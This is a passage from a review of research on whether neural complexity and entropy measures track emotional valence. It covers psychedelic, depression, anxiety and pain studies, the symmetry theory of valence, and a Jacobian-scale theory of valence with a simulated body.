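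Other studies of similar drugs gave mixed results. In the THC study that Carhart-Harris cites, complexity rose along with psychotic symptoms, but that study used injections instead of capsules. *Psychedelics Distinctly Alter Brain Entropy and Complexity Compared to Psychostimulants* compared fMRI scans from three placebo-controlled trials with 79 people in total. Lempel-Ziv complexity rose after the psychedelics LSD, psilocybin and mescaline, but also after the stimulants d-amphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy). Stimulants affect the heart and blood vessels, which can change an fMRI signal even if neural activity stays the same, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the methamphetamine result. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, may lower complexity, although many people enjoy it. Carhart-Harris cites a study in which a low dose had this effect in people.

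### Intensity and pleasantness under DMT

DMT is a psychedelic that can cause vivid visions within seconds when injected or inhaled. Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, injected 13 people with placebo and, a week later, with DMT. The participants lay with their eyes closed and rated the intensity of the experience every minute for 20 minutes. In the 12 people with usable recordings, Lempel-Ziv complexity over the middle and back of the head rose and fell with the intensity ratings. After correction for changes in the power spectrum, the link remained only at the back of the head, over the visual areas.

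A terrifying vision and a blissful one can both be intense, so intensity doesn't show valence. Timmermann and colleagues also had an interviewer go through the experience with each person the next day and rate the strength of its visual, bodily and emotional effects minute by minute. Complexity tracked the visual and emotional ratings but not the bodily ones. The emotional ratings again measured strength, and they included people's thoughts about what was happening to them.

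The study's correlations over time are hard to interpret because most things the drug affects rise and then fall together after an injection. Complexity also correlated strongly with the amount of DMT in the blood. Suppose someone is frightened for the first five minutes and peaceful for the next fifteen, as the drug wears off. Fear would correlate positively with complexity and peace negatively, even if complexity depended only on the drug level. To separate the effects of pleasantness and drug level, researchers would need to compare pleasant and unpleasant moments at the same drug level or the same rated intensity.

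Lewis-Healey, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Time-resolved Neural and Experience Dynamics of Medium- and High-dose N,N-Dimethyltryptamine*, asked about pleasantness separately. Nineteen people, 17 of them men, inhaled 20 mg of DMT in one session and 40 mg in another. Bells rang every two minutes during the 20-minute EEG recording to help them remember when things happened. Afterwards, they drew curves showing how 15 aspects of the experience changed over time, including intensity, imagery, anxiety, unpleasantness, pleasantness and bliss. The researchers then tested how well each of 194 EEG features followed each curve, using 2,910 statistical models.

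Alpha power tracked the curves most closely, with a median standardised association of 0.34 (ignoring direction), then permutation entropy, at 0.27. The median for Lempel-Ziv complexity was only 0.04, and most of its associations were not significant. Lewis-Healey and colleagues suggest that Lempel-Ziv complexity may not be sensitive enough for a small study. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 study had fewer people and still found a strong link with intensity.

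The two teams also computed Lempel-Ziv complexity differently, which may matter more. Timmermann's team turned the changing height of the waves into 0s and 1s, whereas Lewis-Healey's team used the voltage itself. For a regular alpha wave that slowly grows and shrinks, the first method gives long runs of 1s while the wave is large and long runs of 0s while it is small. The second gives a 1 for each peak and a 0 for each trough, about ten times per second. The two scores therefore describe different features of the signal.

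Alpha power tended to be higher and permutation entropy lower when people felt more pleasantness or bliss. The other 13 aspects, including anxiety and imagery, tended to show the opposite pattern. At face value, this is evidence that experiences feel worse when brain activity is more varied.

But the most intense part of the experience was probably also the most frightening, and pleasantness may have increased as the drug wore off. The researchers tested each aspect in its own model, so the results don't show whether pleasantness was related to entropy at a given intensity. A dose comparison has the same limitation, because the 40 mg dose raised unpleasantness more than the 20 mg dose did for nine minutes, but was also more intense for about as long. The doses did not clearly differ in their effects on pleasantness or bliss, which is easier to explain if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are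 partly separate.

The direction also depended on a setting of permutation entropy, the gap between the samples it compares. With gaps of one, two or four samples, entropy was higher during more intense experiences, but with a gap of eight samples (32 milliseconds), it was lower. The researchers suggest that DMT produces large, slow waves that look orderly at the longer gap. Someone who chose the gap after seeing the results could therefore report that unpleasant moments had either higher or lower entropy.

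Another analysis of the drug's effects, *DMT-Induced Shifts in Criticality Correlate with Self-Dissolution*, reports that entropy rises and complexity falls in the same state. It uses "complexity" for a measure that peaks between order and randomness, so this measure can fall while entropy rises.

Lewis-Healey's group found a different pattern in an earlier study without drugs, *Breathwork-induced psychedelic experiences modulate neural dynamics* (2024). Fourteen beginners used breathing techniques that can cause altered states, and drew similar curves after 301 sessions. Higher Lempel-Ziv complexity went with more bliss and with a higher combined score for positive experience. Alpha power did not show the same associations.

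Bliss was therefore associated with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity during breathwork but with lower permutation entropy on DMT. Intensity could explain both results if the strongest moments of breathwork were mostly blissful and those on DMT were mostly frightening. Vigorous breathing can also tense the neck and face muscles, and it changes blood carbon dioxide levels, which affects the EEG. The 301 sessions came from only 14 people, so they are not independent observations.

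### Closed eyes, music and video

What people look at can change complexity almost as much as a drug does. In *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics*, Pedro Mediano and colleagues analysed MEG recordings from 17 people after an injection of 75 micrograms of LSD and after placebo. They rested with their eyes closed, listened to ambient music with their eyes closed, looked at a dot, and watched a silent nature documentary.

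On placebo, opening the eyes raised normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity by 0.025, and music or video added another 0.013. LSD raised it by 0.047 with eyes closed but by only about 0.031 with eyes open. Two studies of psilocybin found something similar. In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, the drug's effects on EEG power and complexity were weaker during a film than with eyes closed. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports a significant rise in overall complexity with eyes closed but not with eyes open.

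These results make it hard to use a complexity score to measure pleasantness. Closing one's eyes lowers complexity by about half as much as LSD raises it, but usually doesn't feel unpleasant. If depressed patients closed their eyes during a recording and healthy volunteers looked at a screen, the patients would probably have lower scores whatever they were feeling. Most resting studies avoid this problem by giving both groups the same instructions, but it would be harder to avoid in a hospital, where some patients are dozing and others are watching television.

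Mediano and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence of a positive link between mood and complexity on LSD. When people had their eyes closed, those whose amygdala activity became more complex also had a larger rise in positive mood. This is somewhat surprising, because Carruthers links the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, mainly to negative valence. The amygdala also lies deep in the brain, where MEG is less sensitive, so nearby areas may have contributed to the estimate.

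Imagery explained some of the link. Positive mood generally added little to the prediction of complexity once the analysis accounted for how vivid a person's visions were. People with richer visions may have enjoyed the experience more. When people watched the documentary, the correlations between complexity and ratings fell to 0.1 or less. With only 17 people, one correlation could easily shrink by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the weakening across many ratings and brain regions.

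Complexity was highest when people on LSD watched a video, but none of the ratings, including positive mood, was highest in that condition. Higher complexity therefore does not always mean a better mood. The researchers suggest that complexity partly reflects the processing of sights and sounds, which would explain why a film can raise complexity without improving mood as much.

### Depression is not a five-minute feeling

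Doctors diagnose major depression when someone has had a low mood or lost interest in most things for at least two weeks, along with symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness or difficulty concentrating. Valence, by contrast, can change from minute to minute. Suppose a depressed woman rates her feelings every hour on a nine-point scale. Her average is 3, but her rating rises to 6 while her sister is visiting. A marker of valence should rise during the visit, whereas a marker of depression should stay the same, because she is still ill.

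Most studies of complexity in depression compare patients with healthy people while both groups rest. A difference between the groups could come from how the patients felt during the recording, but also from weeks of bad sleep, medication or whatever made them vulnerable to depression. These studies are therefore weak evidence about valence, even when the difference is large.

Some studies found higher complexity in depressed people. Li, Tong and colleagues (2008), in *Abnormal EEG complexity in patients with schizophrenia and depression*, found that Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher in people with depression and in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people. The increase is therefore not specific to depression.

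Méndez, Zuluaga and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity analysis of spontaneous brain activity*, recorded MEG from 20 unmedicated patients with depression and 19 healthy people. The patients had higher Lempel-Ziv complexity than the healthy people. After the patients had taken the antidepressant mirtazapine for six months, a second recording showed that their complexity had fallen, though the fall was significant only in the younger patients. Complexity fell more in patients whose symptoms improved more.

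This is better evidence than a comparison of two groups, because each patient served as their own control. The change was also in the opposite direction from what we would expect if higher complexity felt better. But the study had no placebo group, and mirtazapine often makes people sleepy, which by itself could lower complexity. Someone who responds well to the drug may also sleep better, and that could change the next day's recording even if their mood at that moment was the same.

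Other studies found the reverse, including *Decrease of complexity in EEG as a symptom of depression* (Nandrino, Pezard and colleagues, 1994). Both findings could be correct, because the result can depend on the time scale, the patients' ages and how alert they were.

In *Brain temporal complexity in explaining the therapeutic and cognitive effects of seizure therapy*, Farzan, Atluri and colleagues (2017) measured the multiscale entropy of EEG in 34 patients with depression before and after treatments that deliberately cause a seizure under anaesthesia. Depression improved more in patients whose entropy fell more at short time scales, while memory and thinking declined more in patients whose entropy rose more at long time scales. Because these relations depended on the time scale, a single average across all scales could have hidden both.

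At short time scales, complexity fell as patients recovered, as it did in the mirtazapine study. However, seizure treatment often slows the EEG for days or weeks, which by itself would lower entropy at these scales. Entropy may therefore have fallen because the treatment strongly affected the brain, rather than because patients felt better.

Age can also create a false difference between groups. In the placebo recordings from Murray's THC study, people aged 30 to 35 had higher complexity than people aged 18 to 20. Complexity also tended to rise with age in Méndez's healthy volunteers, but not in the patients before treatment. If the patients in a study are ten years older than the healthy volunteers, they may have higher complexity just because of their age. Matching the average ages helps, but it isn't enough if complexity changes with age differently in the two groups. Young patients could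 then differ from young volunteers while older patients have about the same complexity as older volunteers.

Medication can lower the scores. Carhart-Harris cites studies in which sedatives and antipsychotics reduced brain entropy, and he also mentions lower entropy during drowsiness caused by scopolamine. Doctors prescribe sedatives and antipsychotics to some people with depression, so a low score in a medicated patient may be due to sedation rather than sadness.

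The psychiatrist Ulrich Hegerl and his colleagues found that many depressed people stay alert unusually long when they lie quietly with their eyes closed, while healthy volunteers start to doze. In a fifteen-minute recording, the complexity of the healthy group's brain activity could drop as they became sleepy, which would make the depressed group's activity look more complex by comparison. Researchers could check for this by scoring sleepiness throughout the recording or by comparing only the first few minutes.

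Findings in bipolar disorder are another reason not to treat complexity as a measure of mood. *Complexity analysis of spontaneous brain activity in mood disorders* (Fernández, Al-Timemy and colleagues, 2018) compared MEG recordings from 20 people with major depression, 16 with bipolar disorder and 24 healthy people. Complexity was higher in major depression than in the other two groups, and its relation to age was different in bipolar disorder. Recording the same bipolar patients while depressed and while elated would be more informative about mood than comparing diagnoses.

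### Predicting who will recover from anxiety

A brain measure can be useful to a doctor without showing how a patient feels. In *Moment-to-Moment Brain Signal Variability Reliably Predicts Psychiatric Treatment Outcome*, Månsson, Waschke and colleagues (2022) studied 45 people with social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. They scanned each person with fMRI twice, 11 weeks apart, and then gave everyone nine weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. Predicted and actual outcomes correlated at 0.77. Signal variability during a short task contributed more to the prediction than variability at rest, average brain activity or the patients' own reports.

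The measure was also very stable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.80, which means that about 80% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. This stability helps predict who will benefit from therapy, but a measure of momentary valence should not be so stable. A patient might be nervous at the first scan because the scanner is unfamiliar, and bored at the second. If their variability hardly changes between the scans, it can't be tracking those feelings closely.

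A measure can also predict an outcome without reflecting anxiety. For instance, people whose brain signals vary more might learn new habits more easily and so benefit more from therapy. Two patients could then feel equally anxious on the day of the scan but have different chances of recovery.

Researchers could test variability as a measure of current anxiety by scanning the same people while they wait to give a speech and while they wait to read a magazine. Social anxiety is unpleasant and activating, so the study would also need a condition that is exciting but pleasant, such as waiting to open a gift. Researchers would also need to check head movement carefully, because anxious people may fidget in the scanner.

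### Pain, and people who are prone to it

Pain should be an easier test than depression, because an experimenter can start it, stop it and ask about it every few seconds. But one of the larger studies of complexity and pain, *Altered Brain Complexity in Women with Primary Dysmenorrhea* (Low, Kuo and colleagues, 2017), recorded women only when they were free of pain. It analysed resting MEG from 156 women with and without primary dysmenorrhoea, which is severe period pain without an underlying disease.

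The women with dysmenorrhoea had lower multiscale entropy in several networks, including areas that process bodily sensations and emotions. Their entropy also correlated with their depression and anxiety scores. The comparison is between women who regularly have severe pain and women who don't, so it cannot measure how much pain they were in at the time. A pain detector based on these results would wrongly report pain in a woman with dysmenorrhoea on most days of the month, when she is comfortable.

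Years of repeated pain might have changed the women's brains, or women with a certain kind of brain activity might be more likely to develop severe period pain. Worry about the next period could also have affected how they felt during the recording, in which case momentary valence would partly explain the result. A single recording from each woman can't distinguish these explanations.

Recordings made during pain suggest that complexity might change in the opposite direction. Nickel, May and colleagues (2017), in *Brain oscillations differentially encode noxious stimulus intensity and pain intensity*, recorded EEG while applying painful heat to the hands of 39 people for ten minutes at a time. The participants rated their pain continuously. Their ratings did not simply follow the temperature, so the researchers could look for brain activity related to each separately. Stronger heat went with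 lower alpha and beta power over the areas that process touch and movement, while the pain ratings went with gamma activity near the front of the brain.

The team did not compute entropy or Lempel-Ziv complexity. Less alpha power usually makes an EEG less regular, as it seems to on psychedelics, so painful heat might raise complexity. If it did so by lowering alpha power, complexity would follow how hot the stimulus was more closely than how much it hurt. Gamma activity, which did follow the pain ratings, could also raise complexity, but some of it may have come from muscles, since people often tense their faces when something hurts.

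A better study of period pain (dysmenorrhoea) would record the same women during painful periods and on pain-free days. Hormone levels differ between these days, so women without dysmenorrhoea would need recordings at the same points in their cycle. If complexity is low in women with dysmenorrhoea but rises when their pain starts, comparing them with other women would suggest that pain lowers complexity, while comparing each woman's painful and pain-free days would suggest that pain raises it. Only the second comparison would be relevant to a nurse judging whether a patient is in pain now.

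### No stable direction

Brain diversity does not vary with feeling in a consistent direction across these conditions. Differences between measures explain only some of the disagreement, because the results vary even for Lempel-Ziv complexity alone. It was higher when people felt bliss during breathwork, and higher in patients with depression in the studies by Li and Méndez, but it did not clearly change when methamphetamine made people elated. A doctor who saw a patient's complexity rise would need to know a lot about the situation to guess whether the patient felt better or worse, and that knowledge might make the complexity score unnecessary.

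This doesn't rule out a stable relation within one person in one kind of situation. Some people with depression feel worst in the early morning and noticeably better by evening. To test for such a relation, researchers could record the same patients at both times for a week, ask how pleasant or unpleasant they felt during each recording, and measure their sleepiness separately. The diagnosis would be the same in every recording and the medication could be too, so any link between the ratings and complexity that remained after accounting for sleepiness would be more likely to reflect how the patients felt at the time.

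## Theories that place valence in the symmetry or scale of neural dynamics

Two theories claim that valence is identical to a single mathematical quantity, though not one that measures diversity. In one, an experience is pleasant when its structure is symmetrical. In the other, a feeling is good or bad depending on whether the body's own signals are making the system more or less responsive.

### Pleasantness as symmetry

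The symmetry theory of valence first appeared in Michael Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016). Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson developed it at the Qualia Research Institute in San Francisco. In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez-Emilsson (2020) assumes that every experience has a mathematical description with the same structure as the experience, and proposes that the more symmetrical this description is, the more pleasant the experience.

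A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and a circle after a turn of any size, so the circle has more symmetries. A repeating wave has symmetry in time, because shifting it by one cycle leaves it unchanged. Nobody knows how to write the mathematical description of an experience, so researchers can't count its symmetries directly and have to look for indirect signs of them in brain activity, breathing or people's reports.

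Many of Gómez-Emilsson's examples come from touch and sound. He describes a massage as a smooth, harmonious pattern of touch, and bodily pain as full of pinch points and breaks. Middle C and the C sharp above it sound rough when played together because their sound waves drift in and out of step about 16 times per second. Two notes an octave apart sound smoother because their overtones line up. He suggests that brain rhythms can clash or fit together in a similar way.

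These examples are weak evidence about the brain, because a stimulus and the brain's response to it can differ in symmetry. Gómez-Emilsson accepts part of this point. He puts little weight on people's preference for symmetrical faces, which evolution could explain. He also thinks that evolution wired the nervous system to become more symmetrical when someone eats high-calorie food, not that the food itself is symmetrical.

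He explains the brain's "pleasure centres" in the same way, arguing that activating them feels good because they help distant parts of the brain synchronise. This suggests a fairly clear test. If researchers activated a pleasure centre but prevented the wider synchrony, the pleasure should disappear, and if they produced the synchrony without activating the pleasure centre, the person should still feel good. Most theories of reward would predict the opposite in at least one of these cases.

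### Sorting brain harmonics into consonance, dissonance and noise

The proposed brain measure builds on a method that Selen Atasoy and colleagues published in 2016. When a metal plate covered in sand vibrates, the sand gathers into patterns that depend on the plate's shape. Atasoy's team calculated the corresponding patterns for the brain from a map of its connections. The team calls these patterns harmonics and describes brain activity at any moment as a weighted sum of them.

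Gómez Emilsson, in *Quantifying Bliss*, proposes to get from these harmonics to valence in four steps:

1. Record brain activity with fMRI and work out how strongly each harmonic is present.
2. Count whatever the harmonics cannot explain as noise.
3. Compare every pair of harmonics. If their frequencies are close enough to clash, count the pair as dissonant, with a weight that depends on the weaker of the two.
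4. Subtract the total dissonance from all the interactions that could have occurred. The remainder is consonance.

Suppose a brain has three active harmonics with strengths of 5, 3 and 2. If each pair's weight is the strength of its weaker harmonic, the weights are 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 7. If only the two strongest harmonics clash, dissonance is 3 and consonance is the remaining 4. If none clash, dissonance is 0 and consonance is 7.

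The result depends on how close two frequencies must be to count as clashing. For sounds, researchers can estimate this window by asking listeners which pairs of tones sound rough. Gómez Emilsson expects a similar window for brain harmonics but doesn't say how wide it is. In the example, a slightly narrower window could lower the dissonance score from 3 to 0.

Consonance in this sense is also not quite the same as symmetry. Rhythms at 5 and 10 cycles per second together form a pattern that repeats five times per second, while rhythms at 5 and 13.7 cycles form one that repeats only once every ten seconds. If the rhythms in each pair are too far apart in frequency to clash, both pairs count as consonant under the subtraction, although the first has much more symmetry in time. fMRI is too slow to detect such fast rhythms, so the measure would have to rely on much slower changes and on the harmonics'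 spatial patterns.

Gómez Emilsson predicts that consonance will rise with pleasant feelings, dissonance with unpleasant ones, and noise with emotional numbness. Consonance and dissonance are separate quantities, so both can be high at once, which would allow for mixed feelings. He also makes predictions for several kinds of drugs.

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High | High | Low |
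| MDMA | High, at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| SSRI antidepressants | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids, at euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced | Slightly increased |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little change | Reduced |

He thinks psychedelics and SSRIs both make brain activity less predictable, but that psychedelics make feelings more extreme and SSRIs blunt them. He doesn't use plain entropy because it might rise equally with both kinds of drug, whereas his measure should distinguish them.

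### Perfect order, flawed order and noise

Based on the symmetry theory, Gómez-Emilsson predicts that the most pleasant experiences contain almost no information, because a perfectly regular pattern takes very little to describe. He expects experiences close to white noise to be neutral, and the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular, with a few flaws that cause strong dissonance.

Three strings of sixteen digits illustrate the idea:

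| Kind of pattern | String | Lempel-Ziv count | Predicted feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0101010101010101 | 3 | Very pleasant |
| Order with one flaw | 0101010110101010 | 4 | Very unpleasant |
| Irregular | 0001101001000101 | 6 | Close to neutral |

As complexity rises from 3 to 4 to 6, the predicted feeling goes from very good to very bad to neutral. This fits neither a straight line nor the inverted U. It also reverses the idea that richness limits how good or bad an experience can be, since the simplest experiences are the most extreme. If the theory is right, low complexity would suggest that a feeling was strong, but not whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

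Gómez-Emilsson uses this pattern to explain why people describe 5-MeO-DMT as either one of the best or one of the worst experiences of their lives. He thinks ordinary DMT produces more complicated experiences, with pleasant and unpleasant parts at the same time. The explanation fits the reports, but it came after them, and nobody measured how regular these experiences were before finding out how they felt.

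In Keshmiri's film study, entropy was lowest during neutral films, whereas the symmetry theory might lead us to expect it to be highest. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because differential entropy mostly reflects amplitude and someone watching a dull film may not be in a noisy state.

Gómez-Emilsson's main EEG evidence comes from jhana meditation. One part of the recordings had strong rhythms at 5.6 and 11.23 cycles per second, the second almost exactly twice as fast as the first. He takes this as a sign of consonance during bliss. However, any repeating wave that isn't a sine wave has components at multiples of its main frequency, so a single rhythm with sharp peaks would produce the same pattern. The spiky waves in some epileptic seizures produce it too. The two frequencies therefore don't show that separate brain rhythms had become tuned to each other.

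He also cites a recording in which 5-MeO-DMT increased coherence, a measure of how consistently signals from different places stay synchronized. But he adds that very unpleasant states could also have high average coherence, for example if half the brain followed one rhythm and the other half a slightly different one. So we cannot tell from the average whether the experience was good or bad.

According to Gómez Emilsson, Atasoy reported in a 2017 talk that positive feelings on LSD went with high-frequency harmonics. Gómez Emilsson says the symmetry theory could have predicted this, but he did not predict it beforehand. High-frequency harmonics can also be consonant or dissonant, just as a high note on a piano can be part of a pleasant chord or a harsh one.

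No published study seems to have compared the consonance measure with people's ratings of their feelings. In 2020, Gómez-Emilsson said his group was still working on such a test. He thought success would validate the theory but failure would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in the brain in other ways. A failed test might indeed mean only that harmonics are a poor measure of symmetry. Likewise, a successful test would support the measure more than the theory, since consonance could predict pleasantness even if pleasantness consists of something else.

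### Why dissonance should hurt

Critics' most basic objection is that the theory doesn't explain why dissonance between brain rhythms would feel bad. People's dislike of clashing notes is a response to sounds they hear, and they don't hear their brain rhythms.

Supporters reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists cannot say why the speed of light has the value it does, and they have often found true laws by looking for symmetrical equations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists accepted those equations when experiments confirmed their precise predictions, and the symmetry theory doesn't yet have comparable results. Still, any identity claim about valence would face a similar question. Someone who thinks pleasure consists in the activity of certain neurons also has to say why that activity feels good.

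A related objection is that valence is part of the brain's calculations, so it shouldn't depend on whether brain activity forms a neat overall pattern. Pain, for example, makes people pull their hands away, protect injuries and avoid similar dangers later. Similarly, a chess program's chances of winning depend on what the digits in its memory represent. If the program were winning whenever those digits formed a regular pattern, that would seem like a coincidence. Supporters answer that the brain may compute with waves, in which case the overall pattern would be part of the calculation.

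It is also unclear how symmetry connects to particular pain signals. When someone burns a finger, signals travel along specific nerves to specific parts of the brain. The theory has to explain how these signals disturb a pattern across the whole brain, and how that disturbance makes the person say "ow" and reach for cold water. A single neuron receives input from only a tiny part of the brain, so there is no obvious way for it to respond to the symmetry of the whole pattern.

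Supporters suggest that symmetry exists at several scales, with small and large regions affecting each other. They also compare pain to a fly landing in a spider's web, where the spider can locate the fly by how it disturbs the web's regular vibrations. This comparison shows how a broken symmetry could carry information about location, but it doesn't explain why a burn causes more dissonance than a gentle touch, which also activates one small patch of skin. Evolution could have wired burns to cause dissonance, but only if dissonance already made animals avoid things, and the theory still needs to explain how dissonance does that.

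Critics also ask what "symmetry" means. A severe toothache seems simple, so it might count as highly symmetrical and therefore pleasant. Gómez-Emilsson could say that the toothache is almost symmetrical but has a flaw that makes it painful. To test this, researchers would need to detect the flaw without asking whether the person was in pain. Supporters expect the right definition to become clear once scientists find the mathematical description of experience. Until then, the theory can fit a simple experience whether it feels wonderful or awful.

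### Valence as a change in responsiveness

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) uses an exactly defined quantity that depends on how strongly a system's actions respond to small changes. "Actions" include both the firing of neurons and the movement of limbs.

A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities. Suppose a system has two actions, each controlled by its own connection. A small increase in the first connection changes the first action by three times as much, a small increase in the second changes the second action by four times as much, and neither affects the other action. The Jacobian is

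J = [3 0; 0 4]

where each row belongs to an action and each column to a connection. Its scale is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

scale = ‖J‖ = √(3² + 0² + 0² + 4²) = 5

The Jacobian's scale measures how responsive the system is overall. Dividing every entry by the scale gives the Jacobian's shape, which describes how the responsiveness is distributed. Two systems can have the same shape but different scales.

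Balduzzi works with the logarithm of the scale, λ = log ‖J‖. (Logarithms in this section are natural.) If the system does not respond to anything, the scale is zero and λ is minus infinity. He calls the set of such states the terminal set, which roughly means death. In his theory, feeling bad is moving towards this set and feeling good is moving away from it, but only when the movement comes through the body's signals about its own condition. These "internal inputs" include signals from pain receptors, hormones that signal hunger, and the brain's forecasts of its energy supply.

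Valence is then

v = Σ (∂λ/∂u) × (du/dt)

where the sum is over all the internal inputs u. For each one, ∂λ/∂u is how much a small change in that signal affects λ, and du/dt is how fast the signal is changing. If a hunger signal rises by 2 units per second and each unit lowers λ by 0.1, it contributes −0.2 per second.

This definition has a natural neutral point, because valence is zero when the signals leave λ unchanged. It also explains how a feeling can be mixed, since the total is one number but can include both positive and negative terms. Someone who eats while their ankle hurts could have a positive term from the energy signal and a negative one from pain receptors.

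Like the free-energy theories, Balduzzi's theory equates valence with a rate of change. But free energy depends on a model of the world, whereas λ depends on how responsive the system is. Balduzzi also limits valence to systems that have to act to sustain themselves, as an animal does by eating.

### Separating scale from shape

The distinction between scale and shape allows diversity and valence to vary independently. A measure of diversity that fits this framework is effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a system can respond. To compute it, we need the Jacobian's singular values, which give the strength of the response in each of those directions. In the example above, they are 3 and 4. One common formula is

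effective rank = (sum of squared singular values)² / (sum of their fourth powers)

For 3 and 4, this is 25²/(81 + 256), or about 1.85.

Suppose a signal from the body halves every sensitivity. The singular values fall to 1.5 and 2, and the scale falls from 5 to 2.5. The log scale changes by log(1/2), or −0.69, so the feeling is negative. The effective rank stays at 1.85 because every direction weakens by the same proportion. Any diversity measure that depends only on the shape would also stay the same, so it could not show that the feeling is negative.

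Suppose the singular values change from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The scale is 1 before and after, because 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. The effective rank rises from 1 to 2, so the system can respond in twice as many independent ways. If the scale also stays constant during the change, then on Balduzzi's account valence is zero throughout, and the experience might become richer without feeling any better or worse.

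His companion paper, *Differential Functionalism*, uses the Jacobian to describe the structure of experience. It introduces one measure based on effective rank and another for how hard a system is to split into separate parts. Neither measure depends on scale, so they can't measure valence. Balduzzi makes a similar point about integrated information theory, which describes what an experience is like but which he says assigns it no valence.

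The two cases refute the idea that valence must follow diversity, but only if his definition of valence is correct. They don't show that scale and shape change separately in real brains. A painful injury could weaken some responses more than others, which would change both. Effective rank might then correlate with valence, even if valence consisted only in the change of scale.

Where a change happens also affects the feeling. Suppose a system has ten parts that contribute equally to its squared scale. If a signal reduces the responsiveness of one part by 10% per second, its contribution to valence is about −0.01 per second. If the signal affects all ten parts equally, the total is about −0.1 per second. This fits the observation that hot stimuli hurt more when they cover a larger area of skin. It fits a severe toothache less well, because the pain starts in a very small area, so Balduzzi's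 theory requires pain signals to spread their effects through the rest of the system.

### Anaesthesia and unfelt brain damage

General anaesthesia lowers responsiveness very quickly, so being anaesthetised should feel horrible if every fall in responsiveness felt bad. Balduzzi explains that the drug lowers responsiveness directly, rather than through signals about the body's condition, so the fall itself has no valence. The drug also stops pain signals from affecting the rest of the brain.

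This explanation isn't unique to Balduzzi's theory, because an unconscious person would have no valence in any case. The period just before unconsciousness is more informative, because a person receiving a sedative may still be awake while their brain becomes less responsive. Balduzzi predicts that this loss of responsiveness will feel neutral unless the drug also affects an internal input. If the sedative feels pleasant, he would need to identify the input responsible.

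Brain damage is better evidence because the patient can be conscious. A stroke can destroy a large part of the cortex without causing pain, since brain tissue has no pain receptors. But a small injury to the pathways that carry signals from the body can cause severe pain, or leave a patient able to feel pain without finding it unpleasant. The location of the damage seems to matter more than its size. Balduzzi predicts this, but it would also follow from many theories in which pain depends on particular pathways.

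The restriction to signals about the body also makes it hard to explain pleasures that seem unrelated to survival. A healthy, well-fed person can enjoy a joke, a piece of music or a mathematical proof. Balduzzi can appeal to forecasts, which also count as internal inputs, but it isn't obvious how a good joke relates to forecasts about someone's energy or tissues. In his simulated body, positive feeling is mostly relief from a need, and further gains are barely felt when energy is already plentiful.

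### A simulated body

Balduzzi built a simple computer model to work through the theory's consequences. It represents a body with an energy reserve, tissue and pain receptors. Signals from the reserve and receptors raise or lower activity. Low energy and damaged tissue can also reduce activity directly, but only the signals' effects count towards valence. He tested most results in ten randomly generated versions of the body.

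In the model, the reserve E controls activity through the factor

m = E/(E + E₀)

where E₀ is a constant. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises E from 0.1 to 0.2 raises log m by 0.61. The same-sized meal raises it by only 0.016 when E starts at 2. The first meal therefore feels almost 40 times better, which matches the experience that food is more enjoyable when someone is hungry. However, the result follows from the formula for m, and Balduzzi presents it as a check rather than a discovery.

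He then stopped the body from refilling its reserve. Valence became negative as the energy signal fell. When he blocked the signal, the reserve ran down just as fast but valence stayed at zero. When he lowered only the signal, valence fell even though the body started with plenty of energy. Similarly, some people with diabetes lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, and people can feel hungry after receiving a hormone that signals an empty stomach.

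In another experiment, Balduzzi injured one part of a simulated body with 32 parts. Without receptors, the damage had no effect on valence and the body lost more tissue, as can happen to people born unable to feel pain. Activating the receptors without an injury produced negative valence, which resembles phantom limb pain. Removing the receptors' effect on activity resembled pain asymbolia, though Balduzzi calls this the loosest match. The simulated body still pulled away from harm, whereas people with asymbolia often don't.

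A later experiment relied less on hand-chosen settings. The body learned how strongly its receptors should change activity, with the aim of keeping its energy and tissue in good condition. It learned to rest after an injury, and to rest more when repairs took more energy. Because rest lowered responsiveness everywhere, injuries that took more energy to repair also produced more negative valence. When the aim was only to raise λ, the body learned to become more active after an injury. Valence was positive at first, but the energy reserve soon collapsed and the injured tissue was lost.

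These simulations show that the definition can reproduce several known patterns of pain and hunger in one model. They don't show that the quantity is felt, because the model calculates valence from Balduzzi's own definition. Defining valence as the negative of the receptors' activity could also reproduce pain without damage and damage without pain. Even in the learning experiment, Balduzzi chose the form of the receptors' effect, and the body learned only its direction and strength. The results would be more persuasive if the same model predicted ratings from people that simpler models couldn't predict.

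### Steady pain

Because valence is a rate, a signal that stays constant contributes nothing to it. This makes it hard to explain a headache that feels equally bad for an hour. Suppose valence is −0.01 per second, so the body's signals are lowering responsiveness by about 1% per second. After an hour, they would have lowered λ by 36, which divides the scale by about four million billion. The person would be practically unresponsive unless something else raised responsiveness almost as fast.

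Balduzzi says that unfelt changes could provide this balance. In his simulated body, though, tissue integrity and the direct effect of energy both have upper limits, so neither could compensate for long. He also notes that weak, constant pain tends to fade, while stronger pain can intensify as the nervous system becomes more sensitive. That may explain some cases, but an hour-long headache would need continual changes of the right size and direction. He accepts that pain that persisted while its signals stayed constant would count against his theory.

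The theory also shares a problem with Joffily and Coricelli's. If pain receptors lower λ by 0.5 and λ later returns to normal, the negative and positive feelings add up to zero, however long the injury lasted. The problem is easy to overlook in the first injury experiment because Balduzzi adds up valence only until the damage ends, before the body has recovered.

### Measuring responsiveness

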